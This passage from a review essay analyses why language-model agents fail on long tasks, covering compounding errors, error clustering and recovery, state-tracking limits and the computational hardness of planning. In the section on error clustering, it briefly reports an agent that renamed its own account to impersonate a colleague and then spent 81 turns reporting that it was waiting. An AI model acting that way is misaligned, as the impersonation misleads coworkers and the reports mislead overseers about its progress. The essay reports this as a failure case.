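By the same formula, a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693, and raises success on the nine-disk puzzle from 0.6% to 60%. On a test of single moves, the score would rise by only 0.9 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short-task tests can make progress appear to slow while the length of task a model can complete is still growing fast. Doubling the horizon requires halving the error rate, so step accuracy must rise from 99% to 99.5% for the first doubling, but only to 99.75% for the second.

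Similar arithmetic underlies a dispute about "emergent abilities". Researchers adopted the term in 2022 for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these sudden gains came from the way answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a point only if all five are right. As a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

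Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked each whole answer right or wrong, the ability seemed to appear abruptly in the larger models, but when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. Generating more test questions also showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores that give no partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose by giving an image classifier credit only when it labelled several images in a row correctly.

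They did not claim that language models can never gain an ability suddenly, and they acknowledged that token errors are not really independent. The main reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions as training progressed. It measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Both measures are continuous, yet both jumped, as accuracy did, once the model's training loss (its error in predicting text) had fallen below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of twelve benchmarks covering thousands of models that instead found gradual improvement and no classic sharp transition.

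The reply does little to weaken the view that errors compound in plans. A multiple-choice question has a one-letter answer, with no chain of steps in which errors could build up, and the dispute is about the size of models, not the length of tasks. Low scores on long plans also reflect real failures, because someone who needs a working plan can't use one that is 99% correct. The all-or-nothing score measures whether the whole plan works, but a steep fall in it does not show that the planner has changed.

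### The half-life of an agent

Realistic tasks rarely divide into equal, countable steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured task length by the time a skilled person would need, using METR's data on 170 tasks. In this model an agent has a constant hazard: it is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute's worth of human work. Its success rate therefore halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount. This amount is the agent's half-life, and it equals the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

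Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. The subtasks can differ in length. In the model, an hour-long task is equally hard whether it is split into six ten-minute subtasks or into one 20-minute subtask and forty one-minute ones. The risk of failure also stays constant over time, so an agent that has worked for three hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started.

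The horizon formula then fixes the ratio between any two horizons. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. It was measured at 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are generally about a fifth of 50% horizons, which is further from the prediction.

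In this model, the horizon shrinks sharply as the required success rate rises. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700 of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, those horizons correspond to tasks that take a person 51 seconds and 5 seconds.

Ord's curves have one adjustable number and METR's logistic curves have two, but both fitted the results of six agents roughly equally well, though Ord did not formally compare the fits. Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), that the hazard probably falls during a task. A later section discusses this revision.

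The human results already departed from the model. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but it was still above 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. The curve may also combine people of different ability, and Ord points out that combining easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on an agent's curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. It completes 45% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would then predict 20% at two hours, but the agent completes 36% because nearly all its successes now come from the easier tasks.

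A web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* adds that, even if the hazard is not constant, cutting it by some factor at every stage of a task lengthens every horizon by the same factor. METR's 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days, so improvement in agents looked like a general halving of the hazard about every seven months.

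### Do errors occur independently?

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a coin example to show why independence matters. If two steps each succeed half the time, multiplying their probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, the chance is 50%. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the chance that both succeed is zero.

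Real errors come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use (tasks in a command-line terminal) and science. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. An agent in a simulated company needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

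When errors make further errors more likely, the chance of success can be higher than p^t. Mannem and colleagues treat p^t as an upper limit, on the grounds that such errors can only lower the chance of success. At the rates that Rahman and colleagues measured, about 5% of software steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, an agent would have a 25% chance of getting 28 steps in a row right, which is the average length of the software runs. But because the errors cluster, more runs have none, and the chance is 0.97^28, or 43%.

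The compounding view does not require errors to be independent. If every error is fatal, what happens after the first one does not affect the result. Let λ be the chance that a step fails when all earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying 1 − λ over all the steps gives the exact success rate, however the errors depend on each other. If λ is the same at every step (a constant hazard), the success rate over t steps is p^t, where p = 1 − λ. Evaluators should therefore estimate p from steps that follow an unbroken run of correct ones, because the average over all steps makes the agent look less reliable than it is.

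### Is every step equally reliable?

Arbuzov and colleagues object that LeCun's argument treats all tokens alike. They cite evidence that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as text accumulates. They propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where k of the n tokens are key ones with error rate e_key, and the others have a much lower error rate, e_non. Suppose that 90 tokens in 1,000 are key, that each has a 1% error rate, and that the others are always right. The text is then correct 40% of the time, whereas a 1% error rate on every token would give 0.004%.

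This changes the speed of the decline more than its shape. If a text twice as long contains twice as many key tokens, doubling the length still squares the success rate, for example from 40% to 16%. The decline is gentler than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but they describe their model as a synthesis of other work and have not fitted it to data. Slower growth is plausible for an essay that keeps returning to a few claims, but not for the Tower of Hanoi, where every extra move is another chance to break the plan.

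A constant error rate is realistic for single Hanoi moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) sampled moves separately and found that the error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks grew. But Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell as a model worked through a long task in one conversation. A later section examines this decline.

### Do agents repair their mistakes?

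Agents repair some mistakes, but how many depends heavily on the setting. Rahman and colleagues counted a run as recovered if it solved the task despite a first mistake, and 30.5% of runs did. The figure was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests expose errors, and 19% in computer use, where agents usually noticed the mistake but had less feedback for fixing it.

Mistakes that produce no error message are particularly hard to undo. According to *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents' wrong decisions in long tasks across several applications went unseen for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the last step. When GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 resumed their own failing runs without hints, they rescued 21.7% and 23.7% of them, respectively. Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the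 run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. Their sample included only failed runs, so it leaves out those that agents rescued.

Agents also sometimes complete a task despite an unrepaired error. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Full recovery may be linked to higher completion partly because errors are easier to recover from in easier tasks.

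The compounding view can still hold if an agent repairs some of its errors. If it repairs a fixed share r of them, the rate of fatal errors is multiplied by 1 − r, and every horizon grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − r). Repairing 72% of errors would make horizons about 3.6 times as long, and repairing 19% would make them 1.2 times as long. The success curve would stretch but keep its shape, and p would then mean the chance that a step introduces no fatal error.

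A more awkward finding for the compounding view is that in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. A chain of steps that each either succeed or ruin the task describes those runs poorly, even if their success rate happens to follow the curve such a chain would produce.

### What would refute the view

If the hazard is constant, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as steps are added. A slower fall is ambiguous, because combining easy and hard tasks can produce one even when the hazard is constant within each task. A faster fall, in which doubling the length of tasks reduces the success rate to less than its square, is much stronger evidence against a constant hazard, provided that the longer tasks contain the same mixture of steps. Combining tasks that each have a constant hazard cannot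 produce this faster fall, because the average of their squared success rates is never smaller than the square of their average success rate.

The position of the first error offers a second test. If p is constant, an error at move 40 is as likely in a puzzle with eight disks as in one with twelve. Apple's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet do not fit this prediction well. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came between moves 40 and 50, which implies a step accuracy of about 98.5%. A planner with that accuracy would finish the five-disk puzzle about 62% of the time, but Claude finished it almost every time. Its moves seem to have been less reliable in the larger puzzle, although 25 attempts at each size give only a rough estimate.

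## The view that agents lose track of the state of the world

Larger puzzles usually take more moves, and they also give a planner more to keep track of. Having more to track could explain why Claude's moves seemed less reliable with eight disks than with five. On this view, an agent can keep only a limited number of facts up to date. When a task exceeds that limit, the agent's picture of the world becomes inaccurate, and it chooses actions that would make sense only if the picture were true. For example, an agent that believes it is still carrying a key it left in another room will try to open the locked door.

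If this view is right, success should fall abruptly as the number of facts grows, and the agent should get the state of the world wrong before it chooses wrong actions. The main evidence for both predictions comes from Song and Cai, whose agent keeps a written record of the state.

### Three simulated worlds

Song and Cai built three simulators that log the true state after every action. In each, they varied the state size (how much the agent has to track) and the state dependency (how many preconditions link the facts).

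| Environment | Task | State size | State dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle | Move objects between rooms and containers to complete subgoals in order | Rooms, containers and items | Preconditions per subgoal |
| GraphNav | Find a way through rooms with locked doors, keys, switches and decoy paths | Rooms | Preconditions for unlocking each door |
| ToolDAG | Call software tools that need the results of earlier calls | Variables in use | Inputs per tool |

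The main experiment used state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 and dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6, for 16 settings in total. Each setting had 100 runs of at most 40 steps, covering ten kinds of task with ten variants of each. The results therefore, unlike Apple's, do not depend on one repeated problem.

As mentioned earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from perfect success at size 5 to none at size 20. This happened in StatefulPuzzle, at every level of dependency. At size 10, success fell as the number of preconditions rose. In GraphNav, size and dependency both mattered, so the boundary between success and failure ran diagonally across the grid. In ToolDAG, extra dependencies reduced success even at size 5, and neither model tested succeeded at size 20 or above.

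Song and Cai then tested every size between 10 and 20 in StatefulPuzzle, with one precondition per subgoal.

| State size | Runs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 200 | 100% |
| 13 | 50 | 78% |
| 14 | 50 | 52% |
| 15 | 78 | 1% |
| 16 | 50 | 2% |
| 17 | 50 | 6% |
| 18 to 20 | 200 | 0% |

Three more facts take the agent from certain success to almost certain failure, which is a sharp drop even though the measurements are as closely spaced as they can be. Errors that compound over 40 steps could produce these figures only if the error rate per step rose from 0.6% at size 13 to 1.6% at size 14 and about 10% at size 15. A slight loss of reliability at each step can't explain this, because the fifteenth fact alone would have to make errors about six times as common.

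Two smaller experiments also fit the view that tracking is the problem. They used puzzles of size 10 with six preconditions per subgoal, which are close to the boundary. Success stayed between 16% and 20% as the number of available actions rose from 2 to 16, so the agent was probably not failing because it had too many options. Hiding part of the state reduced success from 40% to zero.

These smaller experiments are much noisier than the main one. Four of them include the same baseline setting, and its measured success rates were 8%, 12%, 20% and 40%, so differences of a few points between settings mean little.

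### Which failed first, the record or the action?

A drop in success does not show what caused it, so Song and Cai compared the agent's record with the true state at each step. They scored the match by dividing the number of facts in both lists by the number in either. They counted the record as failed when this score, averaged over a few consecutive steps, fell below one half. If each list contains 14 facts, a score below one half means that at most nine match. They counted an action as failed if its preconditions did not hold in the true state.

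The analysis covered failed runs near the boundary in which both kinds of failure occurred.

| Environment | Model | Runs | Record failed first | Same step | Action failed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| StatefulPuzzle | GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| GraphNav | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| GraphNav | GPT-4o-mini | 61 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
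| ToolDAG | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| ToolDAG | GPT-4o-mini | 73 | 73% | 25% | 2% |

The median gap was two steps in every row. The scoring makes this result more convincing because it averages over several steps, so a record could be scored as failing later than it did, but not earlier.

The agent's design weakens the result. The agent chooses its actions from the record, so errors in the record lead directly to bad actions. It must also rewrite the whole record after every step, and it loses any fact it leaves out. An agent that could look back at its full history might recover that fact. Song and Cai accept that the drop may be specific to this combination of model and software, and they did not test other kinds of memory.

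The selection of runs also matters, because an agent can have a poor record of things it never needs and still finish the task. To measure how much damage poor records do, we would also need to know how often they occur in successful runs. Comparing failed and successful runs would also show whether a poor record is a useful warning, which a later section discusses.

Song and Cai also set a stricter test of the mechanism before collecting the main data. The accuracy of the record, the validity of the actions and the agent's ability to judge its own actions all had to fall by at least 20 percentage points at the boundary. The results did not meet this requirement, so the case for lost state as the cause rests on the order of failures.

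### Was it the number of facts?

The number of subgoals increases with state size along the horizontal axis. A StatefulPuzzle of size 5 has two subgoals, one of size 10 has three, one of size 20 has four and one of size 40 has six. Larger puzzles therefore probably need longer plans, but the limit stays at 40 steps.

An agent that takes detours may run out of steps. In puzzles of size 10 with six preconditions, raising the limit from 40 steps to 80 increased the number of successful runs from 3 to 8 out of 25. GPT-4o-mini solved 46% of the size-20 puzzles with one precondition, so the limit did not make puzzles of that size impossible. But neither model solved any puzzle of size 40, so those results cannot show whether the agents lost track or ran out of steps.

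The subgoals might also explain why the drop is so abrupt. Their number must be whole, so it jumps from three to four somewhere between sizes 10 and 20. If it jumps at size 15, the task gets longer just where success collapses. Compounding errors alone would lower success only from 52% to about 42% if the plan became a third longer, but a fixed step limit could magnify the effect. Testing puzzles with the same subgoals but more objects to track would separate this explanation from the view that agents lose track of the state of the world.

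Song and Cai argue that task length is not the cause, because they found no similar boundary when they varied the step limit from 22 to 55. That scan could hardly have found one, because it used the difficult puzzles of size 10 with six preconditions, on which the agent never succeeded more than 8% of the time. There was no high success rate to fall from. A step limit also differs from plan length, because it caps how long the agent may work without changing how much work the task needs. We therefore learn little from the experiment about what happens when a plan gets longer and the number of facts stays the same.

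The choice of environment is another reason for caution. Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle for the main experiment after piloting three environments with ten runs per setting. Among other requirements, two models each had to show a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring settings, and only StatefulPuzzle passed. The pilot varied the dependency, not the state size, so it did not guarantee the later drop between 12 and 15 facts, but it did select the environment where a large drop was most likely. Song and Cai call the other two environments "useful negative pilots".

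### Do stronger models fail later?

Song and Cai conclude that stronger models still reach the boundary, but later. Their estimates of the state size at which success falls to 50%, with one precondition per subgoal, do not support the claim that stronger models reach it later.

| Model | Released | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | below 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 15.6 |
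| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 18.9 |

GPT-4o-mini is the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, yet it has a higher boundary than both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released more than a year later. The two OpenAI estimates are rough because they come from drawing a straight line between the results at sizes 10 and 20. But the gap between the two models at size 20 is large. GPT-4o-mini succeeded 46% of the time, while the reported effect sizes imply a rate of about 10% for GPT-4o.

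The order reverses elsewhere on the grid. With ten facts and six preconditions, GPT-4o succeeded about 80% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 58%. Neither model was stronger throughout the experiment, and how well each model suits the software around it may matter as much as its general ability. Song and Cai warn against treating the comparison as a ranking.

GPT-4o-mini's decline was also less abrupt than Claude's. With one precondition, it succeeded 99% of the time at size 5, 92% at size 10, 46% at size 20 and never at size 40. The clearest evidence for a narrow boundary between success and failure comes from one model in one environment. All four models are far behind the best models of late 2026. These results don't show where a newer model would fail or whether its decline would be as steep.

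Song and Cai call the pattern a phase transition, but they do not claim it meets the strict definition from physics. The abrupt change they describe is in the agent's behaviour. The next section covers abrupt changes in planning problems themselves.

### Longer paths through the same maze

Other researchers have varied the length of a task while keeping its world roughly the same size. In *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) gave models a written description of a maze and asked for the full list of actions that would lead one character to another. In the main experiment, every maze had 40 by 40 rooms and every route involved two locked doors and their keys, so only the length of the route changed. Each model attempted 40 problems at each length, with five attempts per problem.

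Ramezanali and colleagues describe the result as a universal collapse, and Song and Cai list it among earlier findings of a collapse or transition. But the curve that *seqBench* fits to the results is a gradual one:

P(L) = exp(−L / L₀),

where L is the plan length and L₀ is the length at which success has fallen to about 37%. This is the compounding formula from the previous section with a step accuracy of exp(−1/L₀). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an L₀ of 85.7, equivalent to a step accuracy of 98.8%. On that curve, success falls to 90% at nine actions but does not reach 10% until 197. The weakest, Llama 3.2 3B, had an L₀ of 1.6. GPT-5, which OpenAI released as the paper was being finished, showed the same pattern.

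The fit is less conclusive than it looks. The fitting method gives the least weight to the measurements furthest from an initial line, which makes departures from the curve harder to see. For routes of 40 to 60 actions, the fitted curve predicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash would succeed between 50% and 63% of the time, but in a separate experiment the model succeeded more than 70% of the time. Success rates may therefore stay above the curve at moderate lengths and then fall faster than it predicts.

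As with Claude in the Tower of Hanoi, the position of the first error is evidence against a constant error rate. A mistake at the fifth action was much more likely in an 80-action problem than in a 20-action one. Ramezanali and colleagues suggest that the expected difficulty of the whole problem affects the model from the start.

The typical mistakes only partly resemble losing track of state. Llama 4 Maverick seldom invented rooms or facts, but it left out necessary actions more often as routes grew longer. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes failed to collect a key it needed. A model that makes this mistake might have lost track of what it was carrying, or it might never have planned the detour to get the key.

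When the description contained as many false facts as true ones, Gemini's success fell from over 70% to about 20%. Shuffling the facts had little effect. These facts never change during the task, so the model has to find the relevant ones but not update them, which is a different skill from tracking a changing world.

### One fact to track and many rules

A simpler test separates these skills more cleanly because the model has nothing to plan and only one changing fact to track. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked models to follow a finite-state machine, which is a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. For example, the action "red" might take the machine from "cat" to "desk". The model received all the rules, then one action per turn, and had to name the new state each time.

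The most relevant comparison used two machines with 80 rules each, one with 2 states and 40 actions, the other with 40 states and 2 actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still correct after 50 steps in every run on the machine with 40 states, but in only about half the runs on the machine with 2 states. If the number of possible states were the main difficulty, the machine with 40 states should have been harder.

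Samiei and colleagues think that the model had trouble picking the right rule from 40 similar ones. A wrong choice leaves the model with a wrong state, so it would appear to lose track of the world even though it had forgotten nothing. This affects how to interpret the order of failures in StatefulPuzzle, because the agent's record of the state may go wrong when it misjudges the effects of an action, not because it has too many facts to hold.

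The decline was gradual. A 50% chance of completing 50 steps without an error corresponds to 98.6% accuracy per step. Performance did break down when each turn contained two actions instead of one, because the model then had to work out the intermediate state without writing it down. Letting the model reason in writing restored most of the lost performance.

### Keeping score without writing anything down

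The effect of writing is even clearer in *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which Song and Cai cite under its earlier title, WMF-AM. The study gave 18 models a starting score for each of three people, followed by 3 to 100 changes to the scores. Each model then had to state one person's final score in at most 16 tokens.

Across all the models, accuracy was 84.9% on single sums. It fell to 44.4% with three changes and to 0.8% with 100. From 50 changes onward, no model answered more than 2 of 20 questions correctly. Accuracy depended partly on how often the score in question had changed. On sequences of three to seven changes, accuracy was 52.4% after one change to that person's score, 32.2% after two, 21.5% after three and 18.2% after four or more.

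These averages fall gradually, but they combine strong and weak models. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 56 of 60 questions with three to seven changes, but only 21 of 140 with 10 to 100 changes. If its error rate per change had stayed constant, it would have correctly answered about 84 of the longer questions. Its accuracy therefore fell much more than compounding errors would predict, although these totals do not show whether it fell abruptly or gradually as the number of changes grew.

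Some of the failures came from the token limit rather than from poor tracking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on the 60 shorter questions because it began explaining its answer and ran out of tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens, it answered all 60 correctly. Hou and colleagues therefore warn against treating a low score as a fixed measure of capacity. When they allowed 512 tokens and asked for written steps, average accuracy on those questions rose from 31.7% to 88.0%, and 12 of the 18 models made no mistakes.

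Theory makes a limit on silent tracking plausible. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that the transformer, the design behind most language models, can be unreliable at tracking even a small state that changes by fixed rules. But Song and Cai's agent writes its state down, which puts it much closer to the condition in which the models did well. Its drop at 14 facts therefore needs another explanation, such as errors in rewriting or using the record.

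### Would a correct record solve the problem?

The most direct test of this view would be to replace the agent's record of the state with the true state at every step. If losing track of the state causes the drop in performance, the drop should disappear. If the agent still fails at about the same task size, its difficulty is in deciding what to do even when it has the correct state.

Evidence from more practical tasks partly supports this view. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, lists drift in the agent's picture of the task as one of five recurring kinds of failure. Agents forgot information they had found early when they kept it only in condensed notes or in their reasoning. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes customer-service agents that looked up the right records but later acted with outdated or missing information. Giving the agent an explicit record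 of the state helped most on tasks that change something, such as issuing a refund. But the system also blocks actions that break the rules, so the record alone may not account for the improvement.

An experiment closer to the direct test gives evidence against this view. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested an agent that had to move files without touching locked ones. Messages announced that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether it was now on or off, so the agent had to work out the current state from the history. Reasoning in writing just before each action prevented most of the forbidden moves. An accurate table of the locks did not help as much.

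The two models in that experiment were small, with about eight and nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger ones may make better use of a table. Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt helped in longer episodes and for agents that did not reason before acting. But having the correct facts available was not enough for these models, because they also had to work out what the facts implied when they acted.

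## The view that planning problems themselves become hard abruptly

Compounding errors and lost state are weaknesses of the planner, but a planner can also fail because the problems themselves change as they grow, from ones that almost any method can solve to ones that most methods cannot. Planning theorists studied this possibility long before language models were used for planning. They proved that planning is extremely hard in the worst case. They also found that randomly generated planning problems go from almost always unsolvable to almost always solvable as more actions become available, and that the hardest problems lie near this transition.

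### How hard planning is in the worst case

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for propositional STRIPS, which is essentially the formulation in the first section with a finite list of facts. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. "Complete" means that planning is among the hardest problems in the class, because every other problem in it translates efficiently into a planning problem. Most theorists expect that no method can solve all planning problems in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

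The memory needed stays moderate even when the plans are enormous. With 20 facts, the world has 2^20 possible states, or about a million, and a plan may have to pass through most of them. To check whether a million steps can lead from one state to another, a computer can try every state as a halfway point and check each half the same way. After 20 halvings, each check covers a single action. The computer never has to store more than about 20 halfway points at once, but the search can take an astronomically long time.

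Planning remains this hard even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. Tighter restrictions make it easier. If actions never make a fact false, the shortest plan can't have more actions than there are facts, and the problem is NP-complete. A computer can then check a proposed plan quickly but may take very long to find one. If every action has a single effect and requires only that certain facts be true, planning takes polynomial time. Bylander notes that a slightly modified Blocks World belongs to this easy group, since unstacking everything first always works. The worst-case result therefore does little to explain why a model fails at Blocks World.

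### Very long plans, and short plans that are hard to find

Jonsson and Backstrom's *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation* describes planning problems that are hard only because their plans are long. A computer can decide in polynomial time whether such a problem has a plan, but for every n, one of these problems has n facts and a shortest plan of 2^n − 1 actions.

That problem works like a row of switches, all off at the start. The goal is to end with only the last switch on. The first switch can change at any time. Any other switch can change only when the one just before it is on and all the switches before that one are off. With three switches, reaching the goal takes seven actions.

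| Action | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | off | off | off |
| Turn 1 on | on | off | off |
| Turn 2 on | on | on | off |
| Turn 1 off | off | on | off |
| Turn 3 on | off | on | on |
| Turn 1 on | on | on | on |
| Turn 2 off | on | off | on |
| Turn 1 off | off | off | on |

As in the Tower of Hanoi, each extra switch doubles the plan's length and adds one action, so 20 switches need 1,048,575 actions. No planner can write out the plan in polynomial time, because its length grows exponentially with the number of switches. But Jonsson and Backstrom propose a planner that takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of the plan, and it can usually output the first actions before it has worked out the rest. A planner that fails on such a problem has failed at following a long routine rather than at searching for a plan.

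Other problems have short plans that are hard to find. In *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* (2011), Bäckström and Jonsson separate this difficulty from plan length by changing how they measure the size of a problem. They write a limit of 1,000 actions as a row of 1,000 ones instead of four digits. The problem description is then at least as long as any plan it allows, so a long plan no longer makes a problem count as hard. Under this measure, planning with actions that are easy to check drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete, and the remaining difficulty comes from search. Bäckström and Jonsson also point out that most benchmark problems in planning research are NP-complete or easier, so the full worst case rarely arises in practice.

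### Where random problems become solvable

A worst-case result doesn't show how common hard problems are, so researchers also study random problems. Their standard example is 3-SAT, a logic problem about variables that can each be true or false. Each constraint, or clause, names three variables and a value for each, and it is satisfied if at least one variable has its named value. For example, a clause might require that A is true, B is false or C is true. Each clause rules out one in eight of the possible assignments of values, and the question is whether any assignment satisfies all the clauses.

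Whether a random formula has a solution depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. When the ratio is well below about 4.27, nearly every formula has a solution, and when it is well above, almost none does. With 75 variables, the change comes at around 320 clauses, and it becomes more abrupt as the number of variables grows. This is a phase transition in the problems themselves, since it happens whether or not anyone tries to solve them. Standard solving programs take longest near the transition, because solutions are easy to find only when there are few clauses and contradictions are easy to find only when there are many.

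Tom Bylander found a similar change in random planning problems in 1996, as Rintanen (2004) recounts in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*. Almost no problem has a plan when there are few actions, and almost every problem does when there are many. Very simple methods are enough for problems far from the boundary between the two. The number of actions needed per fact grows with the logarithm of the number of facts, because some action has to produce each fact in the goal. If there are c actions per fact and each has two random effects, the chance that no action produces a particular goal fact is about e^−c. With n goal facts, about n × e^−c of them are out of reach, so c must exceed ln(n) to bring that number below one, which takes about three actions per fact for 20 facts and seven for 1,000. Rintanen considers Bylander's bounds on where the change happens loose.

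Problems with an unreachable goal fact are easy to recognise, so Rintanen removed them to study the hard cases. In one version, Model C, at least one action makes each fact true and at least one makes it false. In another, Model A, the effects are spread evenly over the facts. Every action has three preconditions and two effects, and the goal is to reverse every fact. With 20 facts, the hardest problems had about 2 actions per fact in Model A and 2.5 in Model C. The change from unsolvable to solvable was not especially abrupt at this size. In Model A, nearly all problems were solvable just above 6 actions per fact, while in Model C, 1% were still unsolvable at 9. The change was steeper with 40 and 60 facts.

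The planning programs, however, failed abruptly. FF, which searches forward using an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, had ten minutes per problem. In Model A, it solved nearly all the solvable problems with 20 facts, but at most 4.3% of the hardest ones with 40. It still solved about 90% of the easy 40-fact problems with 6 actions per fact. A planner called SP, which translates planning into a logic problem like 3-SAT, did much better on the larger problems, so another method could solve problems that FF could not.

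A time limit can turn a steady increase in difficulty into a sharp drop in success. Suppose a planner needs one second for a problem with 20 facts, and its running time doubles with every two extra facts. It needs about eight and a half minutes at 38 facts and about 17 at 40. With a ten-minute limit, it solves the 38-fact problem but not the 40-fact one, although its running time is still growing at the same rate. A language model with a fixed number of tokens for its reasoning could fail in the same way if it has to search.

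In Rintanen's experiments, plans were longest when actions were scarce. At 9 actions per fact, the shortest plans for 20 facts averaged only 12 actions. Long plans and hard problems therefore tend to occur together, but here both result from a shortage of actions.

### Small problems that take hours

A set of problems from NASA varies in difficulty while plan length stays fixed. In *Parametrized Families of Hard Planning Problems from Phase Transitions* (2014), Rieffel, Venturelli and colleagues built navigation problems, in which a planner must visit every site exactly once by following links between them, and scheduling problems, in which it must give each task one of three time slots and put conflicting tasks in different slots. A plan for n sites or n tasks has exactly n actions, so at a given size only the number of links or conflicts determines whether a problem is easy, hard or impossible.

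For navigation, Rieffel and colleagues placed a link between any two sites with probability

p = (ln n + ln ln n) / n,

which keeps the problems near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable. With 40 sites, p is about 12.5%, so each site has around five links. They generated 5,000 problems at each size from 16 to 40 sites and allowed two hours for each. For scheduling, they generated 1,000 problems at each size, allowed three hours, and gave each task an average of about 4.5 conflicts.

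Running times grew exponentially for every planner, but the rate depended on the type of problem. FF's median time rose by a factor of about 1.5 with each extra site and 3 with each extra task. For M, a planner that uses logic solving, the factors were about 1.5 for sites and 1.1 for tasks. M benefits from considering several actions at once, which is possible when colouring in a timetable but not when travelling from site to site. The smaller problems had only 10 to 40 possible actions, compared with thousands in typical benchmarks, so even a very small problem can belong to a hard family.

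The measurements describe particular programs and don't prove that every method must take exponential time. Many theorists had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT requires exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lower bounds on planning time that rely on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support. Bylander's result still stands because it depends only on translating one problem into another. The P versus NP question, which asks whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time solutions, remains open.

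### Does this explain why models fail on longer plans?

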